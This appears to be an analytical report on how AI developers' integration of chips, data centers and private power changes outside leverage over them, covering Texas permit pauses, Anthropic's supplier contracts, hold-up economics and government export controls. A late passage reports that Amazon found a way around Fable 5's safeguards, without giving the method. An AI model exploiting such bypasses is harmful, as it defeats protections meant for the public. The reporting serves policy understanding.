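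Abbott described his order as a pause on all new data centers, but ERCOT said it could stop only grid connections of at least 75 megawatts. Data centers that were building their own power plants and didn't need ERCOT's grid could continue, as KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) adds that about 50 counties outside ERCOT's territory were probably exempt too.

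The legal briefing *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (Mondaq, 2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider ways to start operating without ERCOT's approval. But switching would have cost them money. Developers had just put up $50,000 of financial security per megawatt for ERCOT's next planning study, or $50 million for a gigawatt. Under the draft rules, a developer that withdrew would pay the utility's costs and get back only a fifth of the remaining security.

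The August order is direct evidence that private power can let a developer avoid a regulator's restrictions. Both groups of projects were in the same state under the same governor, and they differed mainly in whether they needed the grid. Projects that needed it had to wait, while the others could keep applying for permits and building. The order is weaker evidence of how much the exemption helped, because no public count shows which projects used it and seven weeks is too short to build a large gas plant.

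It lasted only seven weeks because on September 21 Abbott used a different power and told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits for data center projects. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026), the order covered sites with no grid connection, and even separate companies building power plants for them. A developer could no longer avoid the pause by having someone else own the turbines.

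TCEQ's staff continued some permitting work after Abbott's pause. Inside Climate News' *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (2026) describes 35 such actions that two watchdog groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, found in public records. Staff had fast-tracked 14 permits or assigned engineers to them, approved stormwater coverage for 11, certified emissions estimates for seven and issued public notices for three. Abbott's office said the pause applied to approving permits, not processing them, but that could not explain the stormwater approvals. TCEQ later said it had suspended those permits, and it shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

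TCEQ returned to normal reviews on November 16. It soon gave SpaceX an air permit for a $24 billion data center at Starbase, the company's base in southern Texas, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Self-powered projects could again get approvals, but projects that needed the grid apparently still had to wait because ERCOT was not due to finish the audit until December 10. Kern counts Chevron's off-grid plant for Microsoft among the projects going ahead.

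### Which public powers remain

Going off-grid removes some public controls but brings in others.

| Public power | Site that uses the grid | Site with only private power |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a grid connection | Applies | Does not apply |
| Cut off the site in a grid emergency | Applies | Does not apply |
| Refuse an air permit | Mostly affects backup generators | Affects the whole power supply |
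| Refuse a water or stormwater permit | Applies | Applies |
| Refuse permission to use the land | Applies | Applies |
| End tax breaks | Applies | Applies |

Air permits matter most to a self-powered site because it can't run its servers without its turbines. A grid-connected data center also needs an air permit, but mainly for backup generators it rarely uses. A developer that avoids the grid regulator therefore depends more on the environmental regulator.

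Regulators can also use water rules to reach both kinds of site. According to National Law Review, a Texas data center that fails to return the state's water-use survey on time commits a criminal offense and can't get certain water permits. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95 percent of the projects in the audit had responded by December 3, but only six of more than 400 had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers.

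Local governments can refuse a site regardless of where its electricity comes from. The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September to pause new data center applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports that New York began a year-long halt on similar projects in July. A developer can move to another county or state, but this would be harder if several imposed the same limits together.

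Gleeson told Abbott in July that his commission would need new laws to regulate data centers more fully. Texas legislators have already filed several bills for the session that begins in January, when Hinojosa's promised pause would start. New permit rules would have less effect on plants that already have permission, such as Google's gas plant at Meitner.

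## Whether integration weakens outside leverage: the cases compared

Each of the five integrating developers has reduced a different supplier's leverage over it but has also taken on new dependences. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a useful comparison because it has no accelerator of its own in service and rents computing from many suppliers.

| Developer | Who lost leverage | Who gained it | Worst loss within a day | A year without Nvidia's chips | Authority that can still refuse |
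|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Nvidia; Broadcom, on price | MediaTek; gas and engine suppliers at Meitner | Part of one site | Gemini keeps growing; the cloud business loses customers | Texas regulators |
| Amazon | Nvidia, in part | TSMC; Anthropic and OpenAI as customers | One campus on backup power | A large share of new accelerators lost | FERC |
| Microsoft | Nvidia, on price | TSMC, SK Hynix, neoclouds | A site whose landlord fails | Most expansion stops | State and local permit offices |
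| OpenAI | Nvidia, on price | Broadcom, Oracle, SB Energy and its lenders | The Abilene campus, if Oracle cut access | Training slows | Texas and Ohio regulators, through its landlords |
| xAI | The Memphis utility | Turbine and gas suppliers | All of Colossus 2, if the gas failed | Almost no growth | Mississippi regulators; a federal court |
| Anthropic | Nvidia, on price | Broadcom, Google, Amazon, SpaceX | Whatever one supplier hosts | About a third of contracted spending affected | US Commerce Department, over its models |

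All six companies still depend on TSMC, and a halt in its production would end their growth within about a year. Each also still needs something that an American authority can refuse. They differ most in how much they depend on Nvidia and how much a single failure could disable. Google is the least exposed on both counts and xAI the most. If Terafab works, SpaceX will depend less on TSMC and Samsung and more on Intel and the toolmakers.

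### Anthropic's many suppliers

Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* reports that Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of computing commitments in an amended filing for its planned share sale. The commitments run through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. They equal about 13 years of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the largest contracts in the first version of the filing.

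| Supplier | Accelerators | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, the first from 2026 | Only on default |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | To 2033 | Only if Google breaches |
| Google and other TPU providers | TPUs | $125 billion to $150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |
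| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | To 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | To 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | To 2033 | Only on breach or missed deliveries |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion | To 2033 | Only on breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | To 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure its site |
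| AMD | AMD GPUs | Over $20 billion expected | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD breaches |

Amazon says its contract will give Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, with chips from Trainium2 to Trainium4 and an option on later generations. Anthropic's engineers talk to Amazon's chip designers almost daily, and their discussions include the architecture of future chips. A large enough customer can therefore influence an accelerator's design without owning it, though Amazon still decides what to build and who gets it.

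The number of contracts overstates how widely Anthropic has spread its risk. Economists often measure concentration with an "effective number" of suppliers,

*N* = 1 / Σ *s*ᵢ²

where *s*ᵢ is each supplier's share of the spending. Eight equal suppliers give an *N* of 8, and one supplier with nearly all the business gives an *N* close to 1. Using the lowest amounts in the table, and counting all the later TPU capacity as Google's, Anthropic has the equivalent of 5.3 equal suppliers. Grouping the contracts by chip family lowers the figure to 2.6, because TPUs take just over half the money and Nvidia's GPUs nearly a third. Grouping them by foundry lowers it to 1. Dollars are only a rough guide to computing power, but a better measure would not change the result for the foundry. Anthropic itself lists its dependence on TSMC's factories in Taiwan as a significant risk, according to NDTV Profit's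 *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

### Its data centers, first chip and lenders

Anthropic has also started a program called Anthropic Direct, which *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes as essentially setting up its own data centers. Partners will find the land and power and run the sites, and Anthropic will rent the computing for $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. This is closer to OpenAI's leases with SB Energy than to Google's ownership. It should make Anthropic less dependent on cloud companies that compete with it, but doesn't remove the usual obstacles to building. *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (UA.News) reports that Anthropic warned investors about permits, lawsuits and supply problems holding up power connections.

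*Anthropic bets on in-house chips, reshaping ASIC orders* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed on August 5 that it was building a team to design chips for Claude. The chip is for inference, and Samsung is the reported manufacturer (Martindale, 2026, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*). According to an unconfirmed report, DonanımHaber's *Samsung, Anthropic'in 1.300 W'lık yapay zeka çipini üretebilir*, Broadcom is doing the design work for a first batch of about 200,000 chips, each drawing 1,300 watts. Together they would draw 260 megawatts, about a twentieth of the capacity Anthropic has reserved at Amazon.

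If the reports are right, Anthropic would have a second foundry, which Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI still lack for their accelerators. Samsung might also package the chip and supply its memory. Anthropic could then avoid TSMC for this chip but depend on Samsung for fabrication, packaging and memory.

Several suppliers also lend to Anthropic or invest in it. Anthropic can issue Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes to cover its quarterly rent. The notes carry 9 percent interest, which rises to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. After five years of compounding, $10 billion of notes would grow to $15.4 billion at the lower rate and $18.4 billion at the higher. Missing the conditions would also let the notes convert into shares at 85 percent of the market price, UA.News reports. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026)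 reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. AMD has agreed to invest up to $5 billion alongside 2 gigawatts of its chips, according to Forkast. Terms like Broadcom's and Google's give suppliers the most influence when Anthropic's revenue falls short and it has the fewest alternatives.

### Whether many suppliers protect better than ownership

Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of refusing service in a given year, independently of the others. A developer with one supplier has a 5 percent chance of losing all its capacity. With eight equal suppliers, the chance that at least one refuses is 34 percent (1 − 0.95^8), but each refusal removes an eighth of the developer's capacity. The average loss is 5 percent of capacity either way. Using many suppliers makes interruptions more frequent but much less severe, unless the suppliers fail together because they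 share a foundry.

A developer that owns a stage of its supply chain no longer risks an outside supplier refusing to sell to it. But it bears the consequences if its own project fails, as Microsoft did when its Braga chip was late.

Anthropic built software that manages its four families of chips as one pool and assigns each job to the hardware that suits it best. In Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, analyst Patrick Moorhead says that a customer that can shift work this way "negotiates very differently," but that switching is hard, particularly for training. Anthropic also told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its supply, so it has little spare capacity, and its other suppliers could not simply absorb the work if one stopped.

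A developer could try to rent replacement computing capacity, but short-term capacity usually costs more per unit. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million.

Having many suppliers protects Anthropic better than Maia protects Microsoft today, because Anthropic already runs its alternatives to Nvidia at large scale. It still protects Anthropic less than TPUs protect Google. About two-thirds of the money in the contracts table is owed to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which all develop competing models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that sales through the three cloud companies in its title brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. In a dispute with one of them, Anthropic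 could therefore lose customers as well as computing power.

### What the economics of hold-up predicts

Economists often explain vertical integration by the danger of hold-up, in which one party waits until the other has made an investment it can't easily undo and then demands better terms. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave a well-known example in 1978. A publisher pays $5,500 a day to a printer who has installed a press. The printer's best alternative is another publisher, who would pay at most $3,500 a day for the same service. The first publisher can therefore push the price down by nearly $2,000 a day, and the printer will still do better to accept than to switch. The larger this gap, the more reason the two have to merge.

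Oliver Williamson observed that a buyer may have many possible suppliers before signing a contract but few afterward, because each side has by then invested in equipment, sites or skills suited to the other. Some AI chips tie a supplier to its customer more strongly than others. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA says Google's TPUs are riskier to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer companies can use them, UA.News reports. Suppose Anthropic pays $100 a day for a rack of either kind. If another tenant would pay $60 for the TPUs and $90 for the GPUs, Anthropic could demand a discount of up to $40 from the TPU owner but only $10 from the GPU owner. Specialized chips can therefore give the tenant leverage over the owner, which helps explain why Broadcom has guaranteed up to about $43 billion on racks that investors will lease to Anthropic.

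Contracts can limit hold-up without a merger. General Motors' purchase of the car-body maker Fisher Body is the standard historical example of a merger made to end hold-up, but Ronald Coase argued in 2000 that Fisher had not held General Motors up before the sale. Williamson described how companies can exchange "hostages," assets each would lose by breaking the deal. Amazon's stake in Anthropic and Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon work this way.

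Hold-up theory explains disputes over price better than refusals to supply. Both sides of a hold-up want the deal to continue, because idle equipment earns nothing. A government that wants a developer to stop doesn't need the deal to continue, so it may refuse where a supplier would only ask for more money.

### The case that leverage falls

A developer that owns more of its supply needs consent from fewer outsiders. Suppose a project needs the consent of five parties. If each has a 90 percent chance of giving it, the project has a 59 percent chance of going ahead. With three such parties, the chance rises to 73 percent, but if one of the three has only a 50 percent chance of agreeing, it falls to 41 percent. Avoiding the wait for the Memphis utility helped xAI open Colossus 2 quickly, but the company now needs the continuing permission of Mississippi's regulators and perhaps of a federal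 judge. Owning more supply therefore speeds up a project more reliably than it protects the project from a veto.

Integration can also reduce what outsiders see. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can regulate AI through its chips because chips can be detected, counted and withheld, and few companies make them. A government can ask Nvidia how many GPUs it has sold to a developer. Google doesn't buy its TPUs on the open market, though TSMC and Broadcom would still know roughly how many they had made. Losing the outside cloud company matters more, because it can see how heavily a customer uses its chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers training large models, a rule that works only if the developer and the cloud company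 are separate.

Private power plants, by contrast, make a developer easier to observe. Cleanview counted xAI's turbines from satellite images, and xAI had to describe its plant in permit applications. Integration therefore hides what a developer does with its chips more than it hides the data center. Sastry and his colleagues also warned that controls on computing could threaten privacy and concentrate power, so more visibility would not be entirely good. They warned too that better algorithms would weaken those controls.

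Rasgon is probably right that an alternative to Nvidia improves a buyer's terms, though it doesn't prevent Nvidia from refusing a sale. In November 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that competition from TPUs had already saved OpenAI about 30 percent on its Nvidia fleet, although OpenAI had not deployed any TPUs. OpenAI also had no working chip of its own at the time, which suggests that having a credible alternative matters more than owning a chip. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Mint, OpenAI now intends to buy Google's chips. Brad Gastwirth of Circular Technology doubts that Anthropic's strategy is a major near-term threat to Nvidia, because Nvidia leads in performance, networking and software. According to Axios, Nvidia's chips can still be cheaper overall because they are so powerful.

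An integrated developer can gain leverage over its competitors by supplying them with compute. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic, and SpaceX supplies both Anthropic and Google. Anthropic told investors that such suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs," as Forlini reports. SpaceX gains from this arrangement but also becomes dependent on it. Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, expected in December 2026, which is more than SpaceX's AI division took in during the whole second quarter. A supplier that withholds chips to win a competitor's customers would be a poor substitute for a regulator, because it could do so whether or not the competitor's models were dangerous.

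### The case that leverage only moves

A developer that replaces Nvidia's chips with its own then depends on a part of the supply chain with fewer companies. At least six American companies design accelerators, but only three companies make the memory these chips use in volume, and one manufactures nearly all the processors. Without other changes, this makes the developer's remaining suppliers harder to replace.

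But TSMC and ASML could not easily cut off one developer alone, whereas Nvidia could stop selling to xAI and keep selling to everyone else. Integration therefore weakens the suppliers that could stop a particular developer more than those that could stop the whole industry. This matters most when outsiders object to one company's conduct.

Power plants are harder to hide or move than a stock of chips, so a developer that builds one gives local authorities something to act against. Visibility was not enough in Southaven, where xAI kept running trailer-mounted turbines that were easy to see and hear. A regulator also has to be willing to act, and Texas's pause on permits for self-powered sites lasted only eight weeks. A developer that can't easily leave may also become an important local taxpayer, which can make the authorities less willing to stop it.

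If developers move production and power to the United States, the American government should gain control as foreign suppliers lose it. In Farrell and Newman's theory of "weaponized interdependence", a state can deny others access to a central point in a network. It can also watch what passes through that point, which they call the panopticon effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the system banks use to send payment instructions. The United States used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist financing, and pressure from American and European authorities led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012. They stress that a state also needs institutions that can use its legal authority.

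Wafers from Arizona, packaging by Intel and gas plants in Texas would all come under American jurisdiction, while ASML's machines and SK Hynix's memory would remain mostly under foreign control. The US government would gain leverage at Taiwan's expense, but the Justice Department's defense of xAI's turbines suggests it might not want to use it. Farrell and Newman also acknowledge that countries threatened with a cutoff have a reason to build their own networks, so using a chokepoint repeatedly can weaken it.

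### Having leverage and using it

A supplier with the physical ability to stop a developer may lose too much by doing so, or lack the legal right.

| Who might refuse | What it would lose | Legal position | Who else would have to refuse | Warning for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sales, and part of its investment if the customer is OpenAI | Can decline new orders; must honor contracts | AMD, Google, Amazon and GPU rental companies | Months before existing computing falls noticeably |
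| TSMC | Little, while other customers are waiting | Can decline new orders; must honor contracts | Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies | Months |
| Amazon, if it refused Anthropic | Contracted payments and part of the value of its stake | Probably a breach, unless Anthropic had defaulted | Anthropic's other suppliers | Possibly none |
| SpaceX, if it refused Anthropic | About $3.1 billion a month | Can end the contract from early 2027 | Anthropic's other suppliers | 90 days |
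| Interstate pipeline company | A customer's fees | Federal law bars undue discrimination | None, if the site has one pipeline | Hours |
| United States government | Tax revenue, military services and political support | Needs a law that applies; courts can review it | None | As little as a day |

If a supplier earns a profit of *π* a month from a developer, needs *T* months to replace it and would lose *L* on its shares in the developer, a refusal costs it about

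*πT* + *L*

For TSMC, *T* is close to zero while other customers are short of wafers. For Amazon, *L* could be the larger part. Amazon marked up its preferred stock in Anthropic by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Losing a quarter of that gain would cost Amazon $12.6 billion, more than Anthropic's minimum payments for an average year. The formula leaves out the risk that a refusal would also frighten other customers.

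Long notice gives the developer time to find replacements, but it also gives both sides time to settle. An immediate cutoff harms the developer before it can comply with any demand. A supplier that wants safer behavior rather than a shutdown would therefore have more use for a contract it could end with notice, such as SpaceX's, than for the ability to cut off gas immediately.

A government's legal authority also has limits. AllMind reports that on August 27 a federal court in California ruled that the Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic with a supply-chain designation. Such a designation can shut a company out of defense work.

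### When a government has withheld something

No supplier is publicly known to have cut off an American frontier developer's chips or power in order to change how the developer built or released a model. Regulators have refused or delayed power, as FERC did at Susquehanna, but their reasons were the cost and reliability of the grid.

The United States has withheld advanced chips from Chinese developers since October 2022. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a less capable GPU made for the Chinese market that Washington had also restricted in October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. The controls made DeepSeek's work harder but did not stop it from producing a competitive model. Axios, citing Reuters, reports that DeepSeek is now working on its own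 chips. In this case a cutoff encouraged vertical integration, although American rules on chipmaking equipment would still be an obstacle to a Chinese design.

In June 2026 the US government restricted one developer's models instead of its chips. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The two products used the same model, but Fable 5 had more safeguards. Anthropic turned both off for everyone on June 12 rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing, calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Export rules could apply to a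 model already running in the United States, unlike a chip shipment into the country, because they can treat a foreign national's access as an export.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, appears to have prompted the order. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with the government that week, according to one source cited in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that CNN learned Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon did not confirm the talks but said governments often asked for its views on security risks.

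Anthropic called the method simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Insider.gr's *Amazon*, a Greek summary of Reuters' reporting. Amazon might have found the weakness even if it had not supplied Anthropic's computing, since Fable 5 was available to the public. But if the reports are accurate, a supplier that would have lost heavily by cutting off its customer could raise its concerns with a government and lose much less.

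The Commerce Department let selected organizations use Mythos again in late June and lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after about two weeks of work with Anthropic. Anthropic kept its chips and electricity throughout, and its older models remained available. Owning its data centers would not have helped, because the order applied to the models wherever they ran. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI replied that such a process should not become the long-term default.
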